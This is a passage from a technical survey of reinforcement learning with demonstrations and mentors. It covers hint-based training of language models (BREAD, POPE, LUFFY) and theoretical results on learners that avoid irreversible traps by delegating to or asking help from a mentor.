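| Q-learning with demonstrations in memory | 0% | 29% | 93% |
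| AW-Opt, a combined imitation and reinforcement method | 33% | 44% | 93% |
| Q-learning with a guide | 91% | 54% | 95% |

Behaviour cloning produced a guide policy that grasped an object only 19% of the time, but this was enough to train a policy that succeeded 91% of the time. With 20,000 demonstrations, exploration was no longer the difficulty, and the methods performed almost equally well.

Choosing the handover point at random in every episode worked almost as well as moving it back in order, scoring 89% and 53% in the tests with 20 demonstrations. Salimans and Chen, however, found a gradual order vital in Montezuma's Revenge. The difference is plausibly due to length. A grasp is short, while the Montezuma's Revenge recording lasts 15 minutes, and a learner that starts at a random early point has almost no chance of matching the rest of it. Uchendu and colleagues note that a bad guide,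 such as one trained to stand still in a maze, could make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

### Staying close to a copy of the teacher

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method that uses the teacher at every step of an episode, whereas a guide influences only the first part. The paper proves how many trials the demonstrations save.

1. The learner fits a copy of the teacher, π_c, to N recorded runs. In a finite environment, the copy chooses action a in state s with probability (n(s, a) + 1)/(n(s) + A), where n counts how often each occurs in the recordings at that step of the episode. If the teacher pressed right on all eight visits to a cell with two buttons, the copy presses right with probability 9/10.
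2. The learner then explores the environment and looks for the policy π that maximises V(π) − λ·KL(π‖π_c). The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, summed over the steps of a run. The number λ sets how strongly the learner is held to the copy.

The proof begins from the fact that the learner could have chosen the teacher's policy π_T. If its final policy is within ε_plan of the best possible regularised value, then

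V(π) ≥ V(π) − λ·KL(π‖π_c) ≥ V(π_T) − λ·KL(π_T‖π_c) − ε_plan.

Copying the teacher from N runs makes KL(π_T‖π_c) at most the order of SAH/N, up to logarithms. With more demonstrations, the learner can therefore afford a larger λ, in proportion to N. A larger λ also makes the search easier, since the number of trials for accuracy ε is on the order of H⁵S²A/(λε). Setting λ to about Nε/(SAH) gives

H⁶·S³·A²/(N·ε²)

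trials. Twice as many demonstrations halve the number of trials, provided that the teacher is itself within ε/2 of the best policy.

The proportionality is more informative than the size of the bound. For the five-cell corridor with ten steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 500 million divided by N, while the best methods without a teacher need about 10,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The demonstrations therefore improve the bound only when there are more than 50,000 of them. In this result, they also reduce optimistic exploration but don't replace it. The learner still plans with a bonus for uncertain transitions, and in most episodes it tries the action with the most uncertain value at one randomly chosen step.

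The same paper covers the case where the learner does not observe rewards. A person compares pairs of runs by the copy, and the learner fits a reward function to these preferences before it explores. This procedure is a simplified version of how developers train language models from human feedback. With enough demonstrations and comparisons, the bound on the number of trials has the same form as when the learner observes rewards.

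### When every sampled answer is wrong

A language model writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. The state is the question and the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and the model can start directly from any state if its input includes a partial answer. In mathematics, a program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

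GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of eight answers is correct, it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and the others score −0.125, so training makes the correct one more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with one chance in a thousand of solving a problem gets all eight wrong 99.2% of the time.

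Language models often fail every attempt at a hard problem and so receive no reward. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a four-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used training set, even with 32 attempts at each. They then tried the usual remedies on a set of hard problems. Adding a bonus for less predictable tokens made the model's text increasingly random but did not help it solve more problems. Larger updates towards the rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model when any one of several answers was correct did not help either, because that reward is also zero when every answer is wrong.

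Mixing in easier problems made the hard problems harder to learn, because training concentrated on the problems where the model was already earning rewards.

### Starting from part of a solution

A model that cannot solve a problem from the beginning may still be able to finish a partial solution. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time would complete a ten-step solution about once in 1,024 attempts, but would complete the last two steps about once in four. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in training. When all eight of the model's answers to a problem fail, the method divides a teacher's solution into ten parts and gives the model the first half as a hint. It then runs a binary search, lengthening the hint if all the new answers fail and shortening it if they all succeed. The search stops when some succeed and some fail, and the model trains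 on that group of answers. As the model improves, it needs shorter hints and eventually none.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that such hints can help when copying is impossible. Suppose a learner must travel from position 0 to position 1,000 in at most 10,000 moves. The teacher takes strides of two positions, but the learner can only move one position at a time, so it cannot copy any of them. At first, the learner moves left or right at random, and even 72 billion attempts from position 0 would almost certainly all fail. But if it starts one stride from the end and works backwards, with ten attempts at each of the teacher's 500 strides, it has about a 98% chance of completing the route.

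BREAD's gains depended on the dataset. A three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO alone reached 47.5% accuracy on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of competition and school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions before GRPO reached 53.7%, and BREAD reached 64.7%. BREAD matched the best baseline in a quarter of the training steps and used a teacher's solution on only 37% of the problems. On the easier MATH dataset, BREAD (84.3%) was no better than fine-tuning followed by GRPO (84.6%).

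POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, uses a fixed hint for each problem. Qu and colleagues selected problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model succeeded at least once, and used that opening as the hint. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints, but never trained it to reproduce the hints.

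| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| GRPO, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The models trained on the hard problems, while HMMT is a separate mathematics competition. GRPO without hints still learned some of the hard problems, because a rare success eventually occurs over many rounds. The hints helped most when easy problems took up part of the training, as they usually do in practice.

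Salimans and Chen's method moves the starting point back to the beginning, but POPE keeps it fixed, so it is not obvious why training with a hint should help the model solve problems without one. Qu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a hinted answer also passes through ideas that the model could reach without the hint. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

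### When imitation narrows later exploration

If teachers' solutions are available, the simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on them and then use reinforcement learning. But the model's answers may become too similar for sampling to find anything new. Researchers monitor this with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are.

Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on complete human solutions reduced single-attempt accuracy on HMMT from 29.1% to 24.5%. They also tried a milder version, fine-tuning the model on the same short openings as in POPE, followed by its own successful completions. Entropy still collapsed, and after subsequent reinforcement learning the model solved fewer hard problems than with POPE. When they stopped fine-tuning early, the model's choices instead became too varied, and it no longer wrote reliably in its own style or the teacher's.

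*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that compares one answer from a stronger teacher model with seven of the learner's own. If all seven fail, the teacher's answer still scores above the group average and provides a training signal. Mixing the answers without further changes gave fast early progress, but entropy collapsed and the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. The learner was mostly reinforcing the teacher's tokens to which it already gave high probability. LUFFY corrects this by multiplying the update for a token of probability p by 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which is about 8.3 when p is 1% and 0.1 when p is 90%.

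They compared the approaches on a model with seven billion parameters.

| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved results in mathematics but made them considerably worse in other subjects. In *BREAD*, fine-tuning before GRPO raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on MATH from 68.1% to 84.6%, but lowered that of a model half the size on NuminaMath-CoT from 34.7% to 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to solutions that are too complex for a small model to learn from.

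Imitation therefore seems to hinder later learning mainly when the teacher's solutions are too difficult for the model or very different from how it writes. The evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, trained on mathematics. Falling entropy does not by itself prove that lost variety caused the poor results.

### Correct answers without rewards

For many questions, no program can check the answer, and the learner has only examples of correct answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied how many examples the learner needs to answer new questions roughly as well as the teacher.

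The standard method is to choose the policy that makes the teacher's answers most likely. Its guarantees, such as the one by Foster and colleagues, depend on the number of policies the teacher might be following, which can be enormous when questions have many correct answers. If 100 questions have ten correct answers each, and the teacher picks at random from some subset of the ten, there are about 10^301 possible policies. The rule that determines which answers are correct may be much simpler to describe, so Joshi and colleagues assume only that this rule is one of R candidates. They prove that a learner given m demonstrations from a teacher who is always correct can achieve an error rate on the order of (ln R)/m, however many correct answers each question has.

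Maximising likelihood can fail under this assumption. Correct answers are always consistent with a rule that is too generous, such as one that accepts every answer. A policy that repeats the teacher's answers to the training questions and writes nonsense for new ones fits the examples perfectly and satisfies that rule.

With a simple voting scheme, a learner can do better even though nobody tells it whether its own answers are right. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the largest total weight, then sees the teacher's answer. It deletes the rules that reject the teacher's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept the teacher's answer but reject the learner's. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, the rules that accept only that answer, which it deletes, weigh at least as much as the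 rules it doubles, so the total weight never increases. The true rule's weight doubles each time the learner is wrong. With 1,048,576 (2^20) rules, this can happen at most 20 times, so over 2,000 questions the learner is wrong at most 1% of the time.

The scheme has to keep a weight for every rule, which is impossible if the rules are all the possible parameter settings of a neural network. The bound also becomes weak. A network with a million 32-bit parameters allows up to 2^(32,000,000) rules, so guaranteeing an error rate of 1% this way would take 3.2 billion demonstrations.

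## 2019 to 2021: environments with traps and no resets

A trap is a part of the environment from which no action leads back to good rewards. Resets limit the loss from a trap to one episode, but a robot in a real building has no resets, so if it drives down a stairwell, it stays there and earns nothing for its remaining time. A short proof shows that a learner with no resets and no teacher cannot guarantee good performance when there may be traps.

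### Heaven or Hell

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) calls the standard example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two buttons, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. The learner cannot undo its choice or tell in advance which button is which.

Suppose that the left button leads to Heaven in environment 1 and the right button does in environment 2. Before its first press, the learner has seen the same things in both, so it presses left with the same probability p. Over T steps, it loses (1 − p)·T on average in environment 1 and p·T in environment 2. These losses add to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. A learner that tosses a coin loses T/2 on average in each environment, and any other rule does worse in one of them. A third button for waiting would not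 help, because the learner would find out nothing about which environment it is in while it waited.

The regret is therefore linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T. Theorists want sublinear regret, where the average loss per step tends to zero.

Resets almost eliminate the problem. If an episode lasts ten steps, a wrong press reduces total reward by 10, and the learner knows the right button from the second episode on. Some other guarantees assume that every state remains reachable from every other. Others, such as the PAC-MDP criterion, compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its present state. Plaut and colleagues treat all three approaches as versions of one assumption, that the learner can make up for any error.

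Optimism and greed fail in opposite ways. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 5 per step in a room with an unmarked door. The door leads either to a room with a reward of 10 per step or to a stairwell with no reward, and the robot cannot return from either. An optimistic robot assumes the better room is there and goes through. If it finds the stairwell, it loses about 5,000 in reward over 1,000 steps. A greedy robot whose model predicts zero reward for anything untried stays where it is, and loses about the same amount if the door led to the better room. More computation would not help either robot, because a robot on its own can find out what is behind the door only by going through it.

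A teacher who already knows that fact can convey it with one action. But the teacher has to act before the learner does, which rules out the 2010 protocol, where the teacher demonstrates after the learner fails.

### Delegating an action to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner the extra option of delegating to an advisor. The advisor then chooses the action, and the learner sees the choice and its result. The learner knows the rewards and starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state.

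1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the learner draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that is optimal in the long run under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If, under any of them, the advisor would never take this action in this state, the learner delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

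If the learner discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check in step 2 for the rest of the interval, and delegates if no action passes.

The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. An action that passes the check under every remaining hypothesis also passes under the true one, unless the learner has mistakenly discarded it. The probability of that mistake is at most η·(N − 1), or 9% with N = 10 hypotheses and a threshold of η = 1%.

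Heaven or Hell has two hypotheses. If the learner samples the one in which the left button is good, it plans to press left. The advisor would never press left under the other hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The advisor then presses left, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the learner never needs to delegate again.

The number of delegations is limited in general for the same reason. The learner delegates instead of taking its preferred action only when its hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor would take that action. The advisor takes it with probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner is following, but never takes it under at least one other. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so each delegation yields information on the order of η·ε on average. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates on the order of ln N/(η·ε) times, or about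 2,300 times for N = 10, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

Kosoy measures regret with a discount factor γ, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1. With suitable choices of η and L, and with γ close enough to 1, the regret is at most a constant times

[N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(τ + 1)·(1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how much a mistake can cost when it is not fatal. If the number of steps that matter, 1/(1 − γ), rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound falls to a tenth of its former value and the number of delegations rises tenfold.

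The bound becomes informative only over very long periods. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, four actions and τ = 9, and leaving out the constant, it drops below 1 only when more than 300 million steps matter. It grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. If each of 20 doors may or may not hide a trap, there are 1,048,576 hypotheses, and N^1.5 is about a billion. Kosoy left bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions to future work. The algorithm is easy to run for a short list of hypotheses, since it only loops through the list and needs one optimal policy for each entry.

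### How the learner can surpass its advisor

Kosoy measures the learner's regret against the best possible policy, although the advisor's policy may be much worse. Suppose an advisor chooses at random among four safe buttons, only one of which leads to a reward of 1. The advisor averages 0.25 per step, so a learner that always delegated would have a regret of 0.75 per step forever. Kosoy's learner uses the advisor only to find out which buttons are safe. It then tries the safe ones itself, learns what each one does, and settles on the one that leads to the reward.

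Here the advisor supplies what would be too dangerous for the learner to discover, whereas the teacher in 2011 supplied what would take too long to discover. The learner explores the rest. This requires the demanding assumption that the advisor never takes a fatal action. If the advisor takes one even once in a million times, the learner can no longer assume that any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor must also have some chance of acting optimally in every state, including states it would not normally visit.

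Plaut and colleagues object that the result does not show the average regret per step going to zero over time. It describes what happens as γ approaches 1, and the designer has to set η and L for a particular γ in advance. The objection is correct, but it matters less if the designer knows roughly how long the robot will be in use. The more serious restriction is that the list of hypotheses must be complete and finite, since no one could write such a list for a real building.

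### Asking for a trial run of the learner's own plan

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner, rather than the teacher, chooses the policy to be demonstrated. Instead of trying the policy itself, the learner requests a roll-out, which is a recorded run of that policy. In Heaven or Hell, it could request a roll-out of "press left", see the run end in Hell, and press right.

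The helper here contributes no skill or judgement about the task, but someone needs a place to run a plan that may end in a trap, such as an accurate simulator or an expendable copy of the robot. The protocol therefore still relies on something like a reset, but it keeps the reset outside the learner's own run and limits how often it is used.

Their environments are multi-chain, meaning they can have several separate regions that a learner never leaves once it has settled in one. For a large class of these environments, they prove that the learner's "active regret" after T steps is on the order of √T, and that it requests only on the order of log T steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of about 1,000 and require about 14 steps of roll-outs. They also report that the algorithm did better than R-max and UCRL, another optimistic algorithm, in some illustrative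 grid worlds.

According to Plaut and colleagues, the constants in the bound hide a quantity γ* (unrelated to the discount factor) that roughly measures how harmful an action can be and makes the bound linear in T in the worst case. The linear worst case is compatible with the stated bound if γ* is fixed for any one environment but can be arbitrarily large across environments. A fall down the stairwell at the first step loses more reward the longer the robot was supposed to work, so traps make a term like γ* large. The result is most useful where some mistakes are permanent but only moderately harmful.

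### Why a learner that tries everything destroys itself

Both of these results concern Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In their setting, what happens next may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and the environment may follow any probabilities a computer program could calculate.

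A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value eventually approaches the best achievable from wherever it then is. This standard is modest, because a learner that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard has ruinous consequences if the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal learner. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner is either destroyed or ends up unable to reach any situation where it could destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

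The proof compares two environments. In the first, a learner keeps coming to the top of a stairwell but drives over the edge only four times in its life. The second is identical up to the fifth drive over the edge, after which every reward is maximal forever. The learner never makes the fifth drive, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second, it therefore keeps passing up the chance of maximal reward forever, which an asymptotically optimal learner cannot do. The same argument works for any finite number of drives, so an asymptotically optimal learner must do infinitely often anything it keeps having the chance to do, including driving over the edge.

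If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether a jump from high enough up would become flight. This was unlikely, but impossible to rule out without jumping. A learner that weighs probabilities can reasonably leave such a question open. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and another action yields nothing now but might begin to yield 1 at some unknown time. After one failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so a learner that maximises expected reward stops trying. Stopping is the right choice, even though it means the learner is not asymptotically optimal.

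The theorem is strongest as an argument against trying to succeed in every computable environment, because the proof relies on bizarre environments where the fifth fall down the stairs leads to Heaven. If a designer excludes these in advance, the proof no longer applies, but the Heaven or Hell problem remains. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If the building's owner locks the stairwell, the robot counts as incapacitated because it can no longer fall down the stairs, even though it has lost nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have lost a huge amount of capacity if it couldn't reach any means of self-destruction, and they compare it to a hospital patient who isn't allowed a pen.

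### A mentor who does the exploring

Their alternative, a learner named Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. It has prior beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs.

At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for stretches of every length. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. The estimate made at the start of a stretch continues to affect this probability throughout the stretch, so the mentor may stay in control long enough for Mentee to see something that takes many steps to appear.

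Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a handover goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's. Mentee's beliefs start with a finite amount of uncertainty (about 20 bits for a million equally likely possibilities). If handovers remained likely, each would yield some minimum amount of information on average, and the total would exceed what there was to learn. Once little remains to learn from the mentor, Mentee correctly predicts the results of following the mentor. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy by observing them. Since it always picks the policy that looks best, it cannot keep doing worse than the mentor. The 2005 argument also combined greedy planning with a model that is accurate about the teacher's policy, but it assumed a fixed set of states and a reset.

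In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The comparison shows that a mentor who knows where the traps are is valuable, but not that Mentee's rule for handing over control is good, because none of the other learners had a mentor.

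Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its own actions are not necessarily safe. Cohen and colleagues say that it may generalise badly and walk into a trap while trying to collect reward. For example, if Mentee assigns a 97% chance to a good room behind the unmarked door and a 3% chance to a stairwell, going through has the higher expected reward.

### The pessimistic learner

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this danger by changing how the learner plans. The learner adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst value among these models is highest. Values lie between 0 and 1.

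| What is behind the door | Belief | Value of going through | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very good room | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A good room | 37% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A stairwell | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

A learner that maximises expected reward values going through the door at about 0.84, so it goes through. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic learner considers only the first two models. The worst value of going through is then 0.8, so it goes through as well. With β = 0.99, it must also consider the stairwell model, which lowers the worst value to 0, so it stays.

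Such a learner would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world from the present situation. Call this X, and let Y be the worst-case value of the learner's own best plan. The learner hands the decision to the mentor if

X > Y + Z,

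where Z is a fresh positive random number, for instance one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. It also hands over whenever Y is 0, because then every plan might be disastrous. With X = 0.9 and Y = 0.5, it defers if Z is below 0.4, which happens one time in five.

Deferral dies out because the gap between X and Y closes. Suppose the mentor's policy remained better than the learner's by some fixed margin. The learner would keep drawing values of X well above Y, and so keep deferring. Each time, it would see more of what the mentor's policy leads to, and models that predicted this wrongly would lose weight until they dropped out of the worst-case set. The worst-case value of the mentor's policy would then rise to its true value, and the pessimistic planner would choose that policy or a better one, so the margin could not last. Deferrals that happen because Y is 0 also stop eventually, since Cohen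 and Hutter assume that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number.

The learner can still do better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the learner eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Respecting precedent

Pessimism also gives a safety guarantee for disasters that nobody has described to the learner. The guarantee covers any event that has never happened and that a program could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. For each such event, the learner's list of models includes one that agrees with the true model until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the second model's weight stays a constant fraction of the true model's. If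 β is high enough, the second model stays in the worst-case set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The learner then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

This argument has the same structure as the proof about driving over the edge, in which the learner had to keep trying because the next attempt might lead to Heaven. Here the learner never starts because the first attempt might lead to Hell.

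Let w be the learner's prior probability for the true model and c the twin's weight as a fraction of w. The probability that the learner ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most (1 − β)/(c·w). With w at one in a million and c at 1%, keeping this below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true model before the learner takes over. If that weight rose to one half, a β of 0.99995 would be enough.

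The guarantee applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. A pessimistic robot would let the mentor open any new door first, whether the door was useful or dangerous. The guarantee also requires full trust in the mentor, because it does not cover disasters that the mentor causes during a handover.

Neither Mentee nor the pessimistic learner can be run in full generality, because both would have to update beliefs over an infinite list of possible worlds and plan in them. Mentee's grid test used a simple family of worlds and approximate planning, and Cohen and Hutter state that their learner is tractable only for very simple families. The guarantee about precedent covers the pessimistic learner's whole lifetime, but for both learners the results about reward and deferral hold only in the limit and don't give the number of questions a learner will ask. For example, deferral probabilities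 that fall as 1/t and 1/√t both go to zero, but over a million steps the first adds up to about 14 questions and the second to about 2,000, and both totals keep growing without limit.

### As good as the mentor, but from where?

Mentee and the pessimistic learner each eventually perform at least as well as the mentor would from the learner's current situation. Suppose a mentor would earn a reward of 0.75 per step in a building, and the robot starts at the front door but falls down the stairwell at step 10. The mentor couldn't earn anything worthwhile from the bottom either, so the robot now performs as well as the mentor would there and satisfies the theorem. Over 1,000 steps, however, it earns about 740 less than the mentor would have earned starting from the front door.

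Nothing else in the theory excludes this outcome for Mentee. The pessimistic learner also has the guarantee about precedent, which makes the fall unlikely if β is high enough and the mentor stays away from the stairs. Its safety therefore comes from that second theorem, not from the guarantee of mentor-level reward. Maillard and colleagues' learner has no mentor to match, because the roll-outs follow its own policies.

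Kosoy's regret counts the fall in full, because it compares the learner with the best policy from the original starting point. Cohen and colleagues explain why they could not use the same approach. They describe Kosoy's learner as taking an action in a state only after seeing the advisor take it there, though the actual rule is slightly looser. The learner can take an action if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it. But in an environment with infinitely many states, the learner may never see the same state twice, so it needs a way to judge whether an action that was safe in one state is also safe in a similar one.

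## 2024 to 2026: asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot that has watched its mentor drive forward when 2 metres from a stairwell will probably never be exactly 2 metres away again, so it has to decide what to do at 1.9 metres. Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of hypotheses about the whole environment to do this, and Cohen and Hutter's needs beliefs about infinitely many possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) described a learner that instead compares states by distance, reusing an old answer if it comes from a similar state and otherwise asking the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) proved that such a learner can also collect nearly as much reward as its mentor in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets.

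### Chances that multiply

The 2024 paper deals only with safety. At each step the learner observes an input, such as the robot's position, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any error that nobody can repair. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is the product of these probabilities. If each is 0.999, the chance over 1,000 steps is only 37%.

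Regret compares this product with the one the mentor would have achieved on the same inputs x₁, …, x_T. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action and y_t for the learner's, it is

log ∏ μ(x_t, m(x_t)) − log ∏ μ(x_t, y_t).

If the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the regret is 0.01, the learner avoids one with about 99% probability. The learner never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers, since in practice people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

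Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for avoiding catastrophe. If the risk at each step is 1/√T, where T is the planned length of the run, the average risk tends to zero as T grows. But over a million steps, that is a risk of one in a thousand per step, which makes a catastrophe practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to tend to zero. The total shrinks as T grows because a learner with a longer run ahead is more cautious from the first step, though it cannot shrink within a single run if the mentor is as safe as possible.

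### Reusing an answer from a similar state

The learner can reuse answers because of an assumption named local generalisation. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Both terms give the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x, one if the learner does what the mentor would do in x and the other if it does what the mentor did in x′. If L is 0.5 per metre and x and x′ are 0.1 metres apart, copying the action from x′ adds at most five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

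Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If the risk rises sharply just above 3 mm, then size in millimetres is a poor measure of similarity, and a better encoding would put the two spots far apart. The learner only has to be able to find the distance from the present input to the nearest earlier one, and doesn't have to know L or the encoding. They prove that without local generalisation, no learner can reliably avoid catastrophe with few questions, even if the mentor follows a simple rule.

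### Why occasional questions are not always enough

Even with local generalisation, a learner that asks rarely may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn at random from a line of length 1, which is split into f equal sections. In each section one action is safe, while the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

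Suppose L is 1, there are 100,000 sections, and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90,000 sections never contain a question, and in those the learner can only guess. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 400,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With a million sections, wrong guesses would be so harmless that the regret would stay near L/8. With 10,000, the learner could ask once in each. The best choice between these extremes shows that the worst-case regret for Q questions is at least on the order of

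L·√(T/Q).

This grows without limit unless Q grows in proportion to T. For example, if the number of questions grows as T^(2/3), the learner asks a million questions in a billion steps. With about 32 million sections, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. In the worst case, a learner that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

The mentor in this example may switch between the two actions at nearly every section boundary. Real rules are often simpler, such as "drive on if the stairwell is more than a certain distance away", which has one switch. Plaut and colleagues describe a learner for rules that switch only a few times along a line. It might divide the line into 20,000 buckets, ask the first time it enters each one, and reuse the answer there. After 50 visits to a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again only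 in a half where it has not asked before. It can make mistakes only in buckets that contain a switch. Over a million steps with L = 1 and a perfectly safe mentor, this learner asks at most 100,000 questions and causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1%, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Simple classes of policies

For more general rules, both papers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple in one of two ways.

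The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best mistake-bound learner. For 32 candidate policies it is at most 5, because the learner can follow the majority. For rules that switch once between "stop" and "go" along a continuous line, it is infinite, because the adversary can always choose the next input between the nearest known "stop" and "go".

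The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every combination of two actions. For the stairwell rule it is 1, because no rule of this form makes the robot drive on at 1 metre and stop at 2 metres. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are not too concentrated, meaning that for some σ, no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region that has a 1% chance under the baseline never has more than a 10% chance. With a uniform baseline on a continuous floor, this condition rules out an action that takes the robot to exactly the same point every time.

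### The algorithm

The 2026 learner adds a check for familiarity to a default learner, which predicts the mentor's actions and ignores the danger of catastrophe.

1. Start with an empty memory of states and mentor's actions.
2. Observe the present state s.
3. Let the default learner propose an action a. It also tosses a biased coin to decide whether it wants to see the mentor's answer at this step.
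4. Find the nearest state in memory in which the mentor took the same action a.
5. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store it in memory with s.
6. Otherwise take a. If the default learner's coin called for an answer, ask the mentor as well.

The default learner sees the mentor's answer only when its own coin flip triggers a request, even in step 5. The answers it sees therefore come from a random sample of all steps, not just the unfamiliar ones.

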